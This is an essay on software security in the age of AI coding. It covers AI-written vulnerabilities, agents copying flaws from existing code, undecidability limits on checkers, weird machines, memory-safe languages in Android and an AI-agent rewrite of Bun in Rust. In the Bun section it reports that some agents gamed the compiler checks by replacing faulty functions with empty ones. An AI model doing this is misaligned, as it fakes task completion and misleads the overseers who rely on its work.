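In an early test in 2021, Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of the programs GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, wrote for security-sensitive tasks were vulnerable, according to *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026). In a later experiment, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one but were more likely to believe their code was secure, according to *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026). Another user study partly contradicted this result.

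The press often reports that 45% of AI-written samples fail security tests and that newer models do no better. The figure comes from Veracode, a company that sells code-security tools. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports it alongside an academic analysis of 7,703 GitHub files that their developers attributed to AI. In that analysis, 12.1% of the files had at least one detectable weakness, and Python files did worst. The two figures measure different things, because Veracode set its own test tasks, while the GitHub files come from ordinary projects, where many files do nothing that affects security.

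More recent academic tests attack the finished program. BaxBench has a model write the server side of a web application, checks that it works and then runs exploits against it. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) used it on 28 tasks in October 2026. With no mention of security, the model produced 26 working programs, of which 17 withstood every attack. When the researchers supplied security requirements, it produced 21 working programs, of which 18 withstood every attack. The secure share of working programs rose from 65% to 86%, mostly because broken programs replaced insecure ones. The number of programs that were both working and secure rose by only one. In two further runs with a coding agent, an AI that edits files and runs code on its own, that number fell from 34 to 31. A prompt that closely matched the tests produced 23 secure programs in the first run,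 but developers rarely know in advance which attacks to expect.

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (November 2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues studied a task closer to everyday work, in which an agent adds to existing code. They tested five recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Their harder experiment used five real projects in C and C++, languages that leave it to the programmer to avoid memory errors. In each of 20 tasks, the researchers removed a piece of code that had once contained a memory flaw and asked the agent to fill the gap. They prepared two versions of the project, identical except that similar code elsewhere was safe in one and flawed in the other. They then used an input known to trigger the old flaw to check whether the agent had recreated it. On average, the share of secure results was 35.4 percentage points lower when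 the similar code was flawed. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%.

In the other experiment, agents wrote 96 new web applications in a project that already contained unrelated ones, using tasks adapted from the benchmark introduced in *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025). The agents did not need the existing applications, but the security of those applications still made a difference of 7.8 points on average. Warning the agents not to copy bugs reduced the effect but did not remove it.

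These percentages don't measure how often AI writes vulnerable code in general, because the study covered only places where a programmer had already made a mistake and tested only for that mistake. It also didn't compare AI with human programmers, who copy nearby code too. The difference between the two versions is more informative, because it shows that the density of flaws in new code depends on the density in the old. A neglected project will probably get worse faster as agents add to it. By the same reasoning, a project that cleans up its old code also gets safer new code, a benefit that the arithmetic of density and volume leaves out.

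### Review and simplification

Optimists reply that the AI that writes the code can also check it before release. Sun and colleagues found some support for this when they asked agents to review their own flawed code, and the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. The agents knew enough to avoid many of these mistakes but did not use that knowledge while writing. When asked why they had written the code that way, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project.

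A review that catches 70% of new flaws cuts their density by a factor of about 3.3. If the code grows tenfold, the review would have to catch 90% to keep the number of flaws level. Two reviews that each catch 70% would together catch 91% if their misses were independent, but AI tools tend to miss the same flaws, as the empty lists for curl in August suggest. Sun and colleagues also gave the agents code known to be flawed, so their figure doesn't measure false alarms. On curl, where most of the code was sound, maintainers confirmed only five of 45 claims as vulnerabilities.

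Someone also has to check each repair. Pasquale, Sabetta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Challenges to Using Large Language Models in Code Generation and Repair* that checking a small patch can take a developer longer than writing it.

AI could also make software smaller. *Security and Cheap Complexity* (Schneier, 2022) repeats an observation by the researcher Thomas Dullien (Halvar Flake) that complicated machines cost more than simple ones for most of history. With computers, it is often cheaper to buy a complicated general-purpose chip and program it to behave like a simple device. Similarly, a developer who needs one function often imports a large library that contains it. A model can now write just that function in minutes and can also find and remove unused features, which leaves an attacker less code to work with. However, the new function has had none of the testing that a popular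 library gets.

Schneier doubted in 2000 that the market would ever reward simplicity, and cheaper code gives companies a reason to build more software as well as to prune what they have. Help Net Security points out that people also use AI assistants to make throwaway applications whose flaws never reach the CVE catalogue. The same article reports that FIRST, an international association of security response teams, advises companies to budget for the growing number of software products they run, because that number affects their workload more than the number of bugs does.

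## What undecidability rules out and what it leaves possible

Some sceptics think AI could never make software secure, however little code people wrote, because no program can answer every question about other programs. That limit is a theorem, and it applies to AI models as much as to any other software. Whether it supports the sceptics depends on what it rules out.

### The halting problem

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single algorithm can answer it correctly for every input. The best-known example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can answer it for every program.

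Running a program is not enough to tell whether it will ever stop, because a program that is still going after a million steps might stop at the next one. A program that returns to exactly the same state as before must repeat itself forever, but checking for repeated states does not catch every program that never stops. With unlimited memory, a program can run forever without repeating a state, for example by writing one more zero at every step.

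Turing's proof rules out every other method as well. David Evans explains it roughly as follows in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. Suppose a program called HALTS always correctly predicts whether a program will stop. Someone could then write a second program that runs HALTS on its own code and does the opposite, running forever if HALTS predicts it will stop and stopping if HALTS predicts it will run forever. HALTS is wrong about this program either way, so a HALTS that is always right cannot exist.

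### From halting to security

Now suppose that somebody has a perfect security checker. It reads any program and always reports correctly whether the program could break a certain rule, such as "never delete the owner's files". Anyone could use this checker to solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program P.
2. Make a version of P that cannot break the rule, by redirecting everything it does to a temporary copy of the files.
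3. Build a new program Q, which runs this harmless version of P and then deletes the owner's real files.
4. Run the checker on Q.

Suppose a perfect checker could decide whether any program breaks a rule against deleting certain files. For any program P, we could make a harmless version that cannot delete the files but stops exactly when P does. We could then write a program Q that runs the harmless version and deletes the files if it stops. If the checker reports that Q breaks the rule, P stops, and if it reports that Q is safe, P runs forever. No algorithm can decide for every program P whether it stops, so the perfect checker cannot exist. Q has to run the harmless version because P might delete the files itself and then run forever, and the checker would then correctly report that Q is unsafe although P never stops.

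The mathematician Henry Rice proved a general version in 1953. Rice's theorem shows that every question about what a program computes is undecidable, unless the answer is the same for all programs. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting. The text can sometimes settle a question about behaviour too. If a program contains no instruction that deletes files, and no way of creating or calling one, it will never delete any.

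### Viruses and access rights

Fred Cohen applied the same reasoning to virus detection. In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) defined a virus as a program that can infect others by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. For any proposed detector, Cohen could write a program that runs the detector on its own code and infects other programs only if the detector reports that it is not a virus. The detector is then wrong whatever it reports. Cohen added that a detector can be built to recognise any particular virus, but that every detector has some virus that can evade it. Researchers have since proved that other tasks in malware analysis are undecidable, including detecting programs that misbehave only when triggered, according to a review by Selcuk, Orhan and Batur.

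Undecidability can also appear in systems that look much simpler than a programming language. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied the rules by which an operating system grants permissions. They modeled the permissions as a table with a row for each user or running program, a column for each thing it might use, such as a file, and a list of rights in each cell, such as "read" or "own". Commands change the table, for example by letting the owner of a file give somebody else the right to read it. They asked whether, from a given starting table, any sequence of commands could put a certain right into a cell that did not have it.

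The commands have no loops and can only check whether certain rights are present, then add or remove rights, rows and columns. But the table can still imitate any Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each row represents one square of the tape, a right in that row represents the symbol on the square, and new rows make the tape longer. The commands can be written so that a particular right appears exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Anyone who could always predict whether a right will leak could therefore solve the halting problem. The question is undecidable even for some fixed sets of commands, because a single set can imitate a machine that runs any program.

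Some other permission systems can be checked. An algorithm exists for systems in which each command makes only one change to the table, although these are too limited to be realistic. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results* notes that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 that can be checked in time proportional to its size. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* later corrected two errors in the 1976 paper by Harrison and colleagues, neither of them in its main theorem. Harrison and colleagues wrote that the theorem "should not dampen the spirits" of people trying to verify operating systems, who only had to work on restricted or individual cases.

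### The exact limit

These theorems rule out a method that gives an answer for every program, never misses a flaw, and never raises a false alarm. Any two of the three are possible together. A tool can answer every time and never miss a flaw by rejecting every program, or answer every time and never raise a false alarm by approving every program. It can avoid both kinds of mistake by giving no answer when it cannot decide. Useful tools are less extreme. A fuzzer reports only failures it has triggered and misses many others, while a sound analysis never approves an unsafe program but rejects some safe ones.

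The limit also applies to more intelligent checkers, because the proofs assume only that the checker is an algorithm, and an AI model running on a computer is one. Random choices do not help either. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, points out that a randomised checker that was right at least two-thirds of the time on every program could be turned into one that uses no randomness.

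For any checker that never approves an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle also shows how to build a safe program that the checker cannot approve. The program searches for the checker's approval of its own code, and breaks the rule only if it finds that approval. Approval would therefore make the program unsafe, so the checker never gives it, and the program searches forever without breaking the rule. The program is only slightly longer than the checker. A better checker could recognise this program as safe, but somebody could then write another safe program that the better checker cannot approve.

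A more intelligent checker can still determine whether more programs are safe. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and breaks the rule if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote. An AI that proved it could approve the program.

### What evidence can confirm

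Pérez-Acle's main result concerns a gatekeeper that reads programs and must back each decision with evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. For a rule of the form "never do this", the evidence against any program that breaks the rule is the number of steps after which it does the forbidden thing, which a machine can check by running the program that far. No kind of checkable evidence covers every safe program, because a program might break the rule at the next step however long it has followed it.

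AI searches for flaws have the same imbalance. A test that makes Firefox misbehave confirms a flaw, but the empty lists for curl in August did not confirm that curl was safe. A mathematical proof can show that some programs are safe, but not every safe program is guaranteed to have one.

Rules about secrets are harder still. Suppose a program must publish the same output whichever of two secret values it holds. With the first value it publishes a zero, and with the second it has published nothing so far. If the second run eventually publishes a zero, the program obeys the rule, but if it stays silent forever, the program leaks the secret. Watching cannot settle which will happen if there is no limit on how long to wait. In Pérez-Acle's model, some safe programs and some leaking ones cannot be confirmed as such. A leak is easy to confirm, though, if the two runs publish different values.

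To find out how often the problem arises in practice, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs with 4 to 24 instructions each. About 1.6% of them broke a "never" rule. Running each program for 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, but running them for 128 steps missed none. The results show that the difficult programs are rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. They do not show how reliable testing is for real software, because random programs this short are very different from a browser.

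Undecidability is a bigger problem for a virus scanner than for a tool that looks for mistakes, because virus writers can test their programs against the scanner and design them to defeat it. Firefox's developers, for example, don't try to hide their mistakes from Mozilla's search.

### From "undecidable" to "insecure"

The argument from undecidability to insecurity has four steps:

1. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it breaks a security rule.
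2. Therefore nobody can establish that a particular program is secure.
3. Therefore every useful program will always contain vulnerabilities that nobody has found.
4. Attackers will find some of them.

The first step is true, but it does not imply the second. An algorithm that works for every program would be convenient, but a developer needs an answer only for their own. Harrison and colleagues drew a comparison with the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can tell, for every grammar of a common type, whether it is ambiguous, meaning that it allows the same line of code to be read in two ways. Yet people have proved that particular grammars are unambiguous. They often use a test that only unambiguous grammars can pass. A grammar that fails may or may not be ambiguous, but most programming languages have a grammar that passes.

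Designers can also choose which programs to write. If a checker cannot settle whether a program is safe, the programmer can rewrite it until the checker can. The Linux kernel already works this way with eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the kernel while it runs. The kernel refuses any eBPF program it cannot prove safe, including some that are safe. Another scheme, proof-carrying code, attaches a proof to each program, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. Pérez-Acle says that, in general, such a checker has to approve every program that must be run and no program that breaks the rule it enforces, and that it may refuse all others.

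The share of safe programs that a checker rejects depends on how crude the checker is. Pérez-Acle tried the simplest possible rule on very small abstract machines, approving a machine only if it contained no forbidden operation. This approved 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. A crude checker that rejected half of all safe programs would annoy programmers, but it would not let an unsafe one through.

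A system can also confine a program without predicting what it will do. A browser does not need to decide whether a website's code is malicious if its sandbox stops all website code from doing harm. Evans sees no theoretical barrier to a perfect tool for watching programs and blocking bad behaviour. The difficulty is defining bad behaviour precisely enough to block all of it without also blocking useful programs.

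It is still hard to prove that an existing program such as Firefox is secure. Its developers did not write it with a proof in mind, and undecidability means nobody can promise in advance that a search for one will succeed. But undecidability gives no reason to think a proof is impossible for Firefox in particular.

A system may also be free of vulnerabilities even if nobody can establish that it is secure. For example, the program that tests Goldbach's conjecture is harmless if the conjecture is true, whether or not anybody ever proves it. The same theorems apply to attackers, so they have no general method for finding flaws either. They do have one advantage, because a working attack proves that a flaw exists, while a search that finds no flaws doesn't prove that a system is secure.

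### Finite machines

Real computers have limited memory, which makes the halting problem decidable for them in principle. A program with *m* bits of memory has at most 2^*m* possible states. If it runs for more than 2^*m* steps without breaking a rule, it must have repeated a state, and unless new input arrives it will repeat itself forever. But even a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory has 2^131,072 possible states, a number with about 39,500 digits.

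Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that always decides correctly whether programs break a rule within *T* steps must take about *T* steps on some programs, as long as running them in a sandbox would take. This is because someone can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finished well before *T* steps, the program would have time to make the prediction false. Harrison and colleagues found a similar obstacle for permission tables that cannot grow. The question is then decidable, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, so each small increase in table size can multiply the work.

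Spring argues in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) that these numbers put complete checking of modern software out of reach. By his count, a program using 3.5 gigabytes of memory has about 10^8,428,839,878 possible states. But the number of states is a poor guide to how hard a program is to check. One of Spring's own examples, a loop over a one-kilobyte list of numbers, can have 2^8,192 memory states, yet a single statement a few dozen characters long can cover them all. People use the same kind of reasoning when they trust a method of addition without trying every pair of numbers.

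Spring replies that even with only one such statement for each kilobyte of memory, there would be 10^1,028,912 combinations of statements to check. This count assumes any group of statements might interact, but in most programs each part interacts with only a few others.

Spring also argues that a network connection makes a computer effectively infinite, because it can keep reading and writing data without end. But endless input alone does not make the question undecidable. A checker for a program with *m* bits of memory can mark the program's first state and every state that any possible next input could lead to, then repeat this from each newly marked state until no new ones appear. It stops after marking at most 2^*m* states, however much data an attacker might send. This is far too slow for a real program, but it shows that the obstacle is computing time.

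### Weird machines

A small flaw can give an attacker great power over a program. Suppose a program controls a door and stores the door's state in one byte of memory, with 0 for locked and 1 for unlocked. The byte can hold 254 other values, and a flaw might let a stranger's input set it to 37. The programmer never decided what should happen then, but the processor carries on with the next instruction. More input moves the program from one undefined state to another. An attacker who learns which inputs cause which moves can combine them like instructions in a programming language.

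*Exploit Programming*, by Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, calls this accidental computer a weird machine and treats writing an exploit as programming it. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) attributes weird machines to the gap between the programmer's idea of the program and what the computer executes. In the attack on curl that Anthropic reported in September, the gap was that curl treated data from the server as one of its own records.

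In the 2016 talk *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks*, Dullien described a stream of input as a stream of instructions. If a weird machine can compute anything, predicting what an attacker could do with it is as hard as predicting what an arbitrary program will do, even if the original program had a simple job. This helps explain why Mozilla assumes that any serious memory error could be exploitable instead of trying to settle each case.

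A flaw does not always give the attacker a useful weird machine. In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, Dullien warns that complexity makes programs exploitable sooner than people commonly appreciate, but shows that a designer can build some software so that an attacker who corrupts its memory once gains nothing. Durusau, a blogger who wrote about Dullien's presentation, says the proof mostly consists of checking every possible undefined state. The example program was several orders of magnitude simpler than most software.

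### Simple input formats

One way to keep an attacker from programming a weird machine is to check all input before the rest of the program uses it. Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* explains that LangSec, or language-theoretic security, is a research effort to eliminate broad classes of input-related flaws in this way. LangSec recommends choosing formats simple enough for a program to check completely. A web page, by contrast, can contain a program, so nobody can always tell in advance what it will do.

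Spring recommends deterministic context-free formats. They allow nesting, such as brackets inside brackets, but a program can read them from start to finish without guessing. An algorithm can also tell whether two programs accept exactly the same messages in such a format, which is undecidable for some richer formats. This is useful because attackers can exploit differences in how two programs, such as a firewall and the server behind it, read the same message.

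Many formats fall outside this group because they include a length field, which gives the amount of data that follows. In the Heartbleed flaw, a visitor could send OpenSSL a few bytes with a length field set to thousands, and the server would reply with thousands of bytes from its own memory. A program can guard against this by comparing the stated length with the number of bytes that arrived, so Spring is too pessimistic in concluding that any format with a length field should be expected to have undiscovered flaws. As Spring notes, Microsoft has deployed code proved correct for reading network messages in part of Windows, and most network messages contain length fields.

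Checking the format of incoming data would not have prevented attacks on the SACK flaw in OpenBSD. The attacker's report was a well-formed pair of 32-bit numbers, which were dangerous only in combination with what the receiving machine had already stored. Simple formats are also not widely used. Spring says that few developers use LangSec's tools, and suggests that companies may rush software to market instead.

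### Whether the supply of vulnerabilities is endless

Spring correctly argues that no algorithm can classify every state of every program as secure or insecure, because a complete list of a program's states would reveal whether the program halts. He concludes that any useful program will always contain more vulnerabilities, but undecidability does not imply that any particular program has an unlimited number of them. A program might have none, even if no general method could confirm it.

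One problem is that Spring treats "undecidable" as meaning "uncountable". An uncountable set is too large to fit into a numbered list, even an infinite one. The set of programs that eventually stop is countable, because each program is a finite piece of text, but undecidable, because no algorithm can always tell whether a program belongs to it.

In *Vulnerability Abundance*, Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) try to support Spring's conclusion with a program. Their Vulnerability Factory is 622 lines of C with 11 deliberate flaws. Each run writes and loads a new module with five more, so after *k* runs there are 11 + 5*k* flaws. They argue that every flaw could receive its own CVE number because each module is a component that a developer could repair separately. The program's counter limits the total to about 10.7 billion flaws, but a version with unlimited memory would have no limit.

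They consider the objection that the program has only 11 flaws until somebody runs it, and reply that vulnerabilities can be in what a program does as well as in its source code. But all the later flaws come from five faulty templates in the original code. Correcting the 11 flaws and the five templates, 16 repairs in all, would stop the program from producing new flaws, even though the supply is infinite under the proof's way of counting. Any modules already written would still need fixing.

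The proof also implies that all possible software, taken together, contains infinitely many vulnerabilities. This is true but unsurprising, since infinitely many possible programs have flaws. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos accept that developers may still be able to find and repair every vulnerability in a particular well-made program.

The factory is more useful as a picture of growing software. The coding agents that Sun and colleagues tested often copied a flaw from nearby code into new code, much as the factory copies its templates into each module. If nobody corrects the original flaw, the number of flaws can grow as long as the agents keep writing.

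Neither Spring's argument nor the factory undermines Mozilla's premise that an unchanged program has a finite number of vulnerabilities. But the rules that determine what counts as a vulnerability can change while the code stays the same. Spring gives the example of a server that looks up internet addresses. Answering requests from anyone is correct if its owner runs it as a public service, but a vulnerability if the owner meant it only for a private network.

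## Removing whole classes of vulnerabilities

Correcting five templates would stop the Vulnerability Factory from producing new flaws, while repairing its modules one at a time would never end. Ordinary programs also repeat a few mistakes many times. Developers can sometimes change the language, a library or the project's rules so that nobody can make a certain mistake again. This removes a whole vulnerability class (all the vulnerabilities with the same cause), including those nobody has found yet.

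### One safe function for every database query

In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* (July 2026), Alex Gaynor, a security engineer who now works for Anthropic, describes an old web application of a few hundred thousand lines. Gaynor had joined its maintainers years earlier to help with a flood of vulnerabilities. Every database command was open to SQL injection, and every piece of data the application put on a page was open to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in another visitor's browser. These two classes made up at least 90% of the vulnerabilities.

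The program built its database commands by joining pieces of text. Suppose a page looks up invoices by joining `SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '`, the name the visitor typed, and a closing quotation mark. If the visitor types `x' OR 'a'='a`, the command returns every invoice, because it now selects those where the customer is x or where a equals a, which is always true.

Nobody reviewed the queries one by one to see which were vulnerable. The team instead took three steps:

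1. They wrote a function called SQLExecute, which takes the command and the visitor's data separately. The database then treats the data only as data, and looks for a customer with the odd name `x' OR 'a'='a`.
2. They changed every query in the program to use this function. A simple search-and-replace pattern handled many of them.
3. They added a rule to the automatic checks that run on every change to the code. The only permitted way to run a database command was to call SQLExecute with a string literal, which is text that a programmer has typed into the source code.

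Without the third step, a programmer could still join a visitor's text to a command and pass the result to SQLExecute. The rule blocks this because a joined string is not a literal. It also blocks some harmless queries, which the programmer then has to rewrite. The rule applies to the program's text, not its behaviour, so a short script can enforce it despite undecidability. The work removed thousands of vulnerabilities in a week or two, and they did not come back.

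Gaynor concludes that most teams misunderstand why they should search for vulnerabilities. Finding a vulnerability in finished code reveals a gap in the project's tools, which allowed someone to write it. A team that fixes only the vulnerability leaves that gap open. Mozilla closed such a gap when it prevented changes to the objects that attackers had used to escape Firefox's sandbox.

Redesign takes time, which a team with hundreds of unfixed reports may not have. Gaynor accepts that individual repairs will take a little longer for a while, but thinks the team will otherwise never catch up, and advises redesigning in small steps that each bring some benefit. ISRG also expects some projects to be overwhelmed if they fix flaws one at a time, and recommends safer languages even to projects that have searched all their code with AI.

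Some vulnerabilities do not belong to any class that a rule can exclude. Gaynor judges that rules could exclude six of the ten most common causes of the flaws that attackers are known to have used in 2025, including all of the top three. The benefit to a program depends on how many of its flaws belong to such classes, and few programs have as large a share as Gaynor's example.

### Memory-safe languages in Android

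The best-measured case is memory safety. In C and C++, the programmer has to make sure that code stays inside each piece of memory and doesn't use it after releasing it. Java and Kotlin, which Android also uses, manage memory automatically. Rust gives programmers nearly as much control over memory as C++ does, but its compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that might use the memory after the owner has released it. Where the compiler can't tell whether an access will stay inside a buffer, it adds a check that stops the program if the access would go outside.

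Programmers can relax some of these rules in sections they mark as "unsafe". Operating systems need such sections to control hardware and call code in other languages.

Android's developers began to prefer memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. Memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities then and 24% by 2024 (Google, 2024). In 2025 the share fell below 20% for the first time (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*). The figures cover both Google's own code and third-party code in Android, in all languages. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, apart from a slight rise in 2023, so the share didn't fall only because other flaws became more common. Google projected 36 memory-safety flaws for 2024.

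Vander Stoep, an Android engineer, also estimated the density of memory-safety vulnerabilities. Android's developers had found one in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical density of about 1,000 per million lines in Android's C and C++ code. Vander Stoep describes the difference as more than a thousandfold. Google (2022) had earlier reported a density of more than 1,000 per million lines for many C and C++ components, such as those that process media files.

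An estimate based on a single flaw is rough. The true average could be five or six and still have produced a count of one by chance, but the density would then be about 1.1 per million lines, still some 900 times lower than for C and C++. The Rust code is also younger, so people have had less time to find its flaws. If the average line is two years old and flaws take four years on average to be found, about 60% of the flaws would still be undiscovered. Correcting for that would multiply the Rust figure by two and a half, which is also far too little to close the gap.

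The single flaw was in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, an image-decoding library, and allowed writes past the end of a buffer. Android's memory allocator surrounds large buffers with memory that the program cannot access, so such a write would have crashed the program without giving an attacker control. Google fixed the flaw before it reached a public release.

About 4% of Android's Rust code, some 200,000 lines, is unsafe. If those lines were as dangerous as C, they should have contained about 200 memory-safety flaws, but Google has found one. Vander Stoep suggests that unsafe sections have fewer flaws than C because most of Rust's checks still apply inside them, they are small enough to reason about separately, and reviewers examine them more closely.

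Adopting Rust did not slow Android's developers down. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes of similar size, and developers rolled back medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Many of the engineers write both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, but they may choose Rust for tasks that suit it.

### Why Google left the old code alone

Most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024. The number of flaws in old code falls roughly exponentially, so Google says it does not need to rewrite all the unsafe code. If the average flaw lasts *λ* years, a fraction e^(−*t*/*λ*) of the flaws is left after *t* years. With Google's average of 2.5 years, 1,000 flaws shrink to about 135 in five years. With the four-year average that Alexopoulos and colleagues found, about 290 are left. Google therefore estimates that the density of flaws is 3.4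 to 7.4 times lower in five-year-old code than in new code.

Old code gets safer only if nobody keeps adding flaws to it, so Google focuses on new code. Its engineers simulated a codebase that doubles in size every six years while new development moves to memory-safe languages over ten years. By the end of the simulation, memory-safety flaws had fallen steeply even though the amount of unsafe code had grown, because little of that code was new.

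In Anderson's model, when developers keep adding bugs, faster searching by both attacker and defender does not reduce the number of bugs the attacker finds each year, but adding fewer bugs does. Changing the programming language therefore has a different effect from searching with AI, because the search removes old flaws and the language prevents new ones of the same class.

Google's estimate of how safe old code becomes now looks too favourable, because AI searches in 2026 found many flaws that had survived longer than it predicted. In the Linux flaw from 2016 that lets strangers take over some servers, the kernel released data that another processor core might still be reading, according to Hackaday. In November 2026 Google fixed a critical flaw in Android's C++ code for making preview images, which an attacker could exploit without any action by the phone's owner. The file dates from 2017,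 though nobody has said when the flaw entered it, according to Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026). The same update fixed 216 flaws of all kinds. Android's yearly shares stop at 2025, so they do not yet reflect these searches.

### Translating old code with AI

Developers could translate old code that still has dangerous flaws into a safer language, but until recently this cost too much. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer and a large group of AI agents translated Bun in 11 days.

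Bun, a tool for running and building JavaScript programs, is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, which, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Bun's developers kept having to fix use-after-free flaws and memory leaks, even though they ran every change through a tool that detects memory errors. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model for much of the work.

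The aim was a literal translation of Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig, keeping the same structure and behaviour:

1. Sumner spent about three hours with the model writing a guide to which Rust pattern should replace each Zig pattern. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
2. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448. Two other agents reviewed each result. They saw only the changes, without the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong.
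3. The first complete version produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which up to 64 agents worked through in parallel. At first some of them "fixed" errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, until Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions.
4. The agents then repaired the program until it passed Bun's existing tests on all six platforms. On one Linux system these made about 1.4 million separate checks. Nobody deleted or skipped a test.

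The work cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. The Rust version became Bun's stable release on 20 August, according to Bun (2026).

Sumner's team had written the tests in TypeScript, so they could check the translation regardless of the language underneath. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objects in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that these tests had missed the bugs in the Zig code, and asks why anyone should trust them to check a million new lines. Kelley thinks projects get rid of bugs mainly by putting engineers to work on them, and points to TigerBeetle, a database whose developers do this in Zig.

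The Rust version does not depend on the tests alone, because the compiler now rejects many of the memory errors that the tests used to miss. The objection still holds for mistakes that neither can catch. One error that got past both was an off-by-one mistake that the agents had copied from the Zig code. They had also made a table much too small, which made the mistake reachable. Rust's bounds checks stopped the program, whereas the Zig version that Bun shipped for macOS and Linux had no such checks and would have written past the end of the table.

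By July, users and developers had found 19 bugs that the translation introduced, and Bun's team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, a program always evaluates the expression inside an `assert`, while Rust drops a `debug_assert!` from the released version. One such line also did work that a feature needed, so the feature worked in testing but broke for users. Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes, though neither count includes bugs that nobody had noticed.

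After the translation, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began fuzzing all of Bun's parsers, the code that reads structured input. The fuzzers ran the parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 repairs. The translation had removed much of one large class of flaws, but the team still had to search for the rest.

Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, is less impressed by the same technique. In autumn 2026 two groups published AI-made Rust versions of curl, and one group reported spending $8,600. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, Stenberg (2026) argues that the agents could do this because models had trained on curl's code for years and thousands of tests defined what the copy had to do. By his count, they turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust. In about three weeks, the original project made just over 200 bug fixes that neither copy has. Somebody would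 have to keep adding such fixes for decades, which takes a community of users and maintainers.

Curl's developers had already tried a smaller step, spending five years trying to add Hyper, a Rust library for web traffic, as an optional part of curl before removing it. In an interview with SE Radio, Stenberg discussed how hard the last five percent of the work was and how much such a change depends on support from users.

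Stenberg also argues that memory-safety flaws are a small share of curl's vulnerabilities. Of the 81 that curl had confirmed in 2026, a memory-safe language would most likely have prevented 14, or 17%, whereas the share in Android was 76% in 2019. But the 14 include curl's most serious flaw of the year, a use-after-free that let a malicious server run its own code on the user's machine. Google likewise finds that memory-safety flaws tend to be more severe than others and easier to reach from outside.

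### What is left in a memory-safe program

The clearest record of the flaws that remain in Rust software comes from uutils, a Rust version of the basic commands that Linux systems use to copy, delete and list files. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, made uutils the default in version 25.10 and paid the security firm Zellic to audit it. Zellic reported 73 findings, seven of them critical (Coopersmith, 2026, *Security audit of rust-coreutils*).

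Canonical disclosed 44 CVEs in April 2026, most of them from the audit. corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch* finds no buffer overflow, use-after-free or other memory-safety flaw among them. The older GNU version, written in C, has had such flaws in recent years. The audit may have missed some memory-safety flaws, though, and people have had forty years to find the ones in the GNU tools.

The largest group in the list came from files that change between two steps of a program. The `install` command deleted the old file at its destination and then created a new one under the same name. Between those steps, another user of the machine could put a link to the system's password file in its place, and the command, running with full privileges, would overwrite that file. Rust's compiler can't prevent this, because the file system is outside the program.

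Rust's standard file functions make this mistake easier because they take a name and look it up again on each call, while C programmers more often open a file once and keep working with the open file. By Gaynor's reasoning, these flaws come from a gap in the library. A project could write functions that work only on open files and use an automatic check to forbid the others, as Gaynor's team did with database queries.

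Other flaws were errors of logic. A safeguard in `chmod`, which changes who may use a file, was supposed to stop people from changing the whole system by accident. It only checked whether the name they typed was "/", so it missed "/../", which means the same place. The program `kill` took `kill -1` as an order to signal every process the user could see, while the GNU version expects a process number to follow. This was a vulnerability mainly because scripts written for the GNU tools relied on the GNU behaviour. The project now runs GNU's own tests and passes about 95% of them, according to Phoronix's *Rust Coreutils 0.12 Released With Fixes Sought By Ubuntu*. Ubuntu kept the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` in its April release because of the file flaws, then moved fully to the Rust tools in version 26.10.

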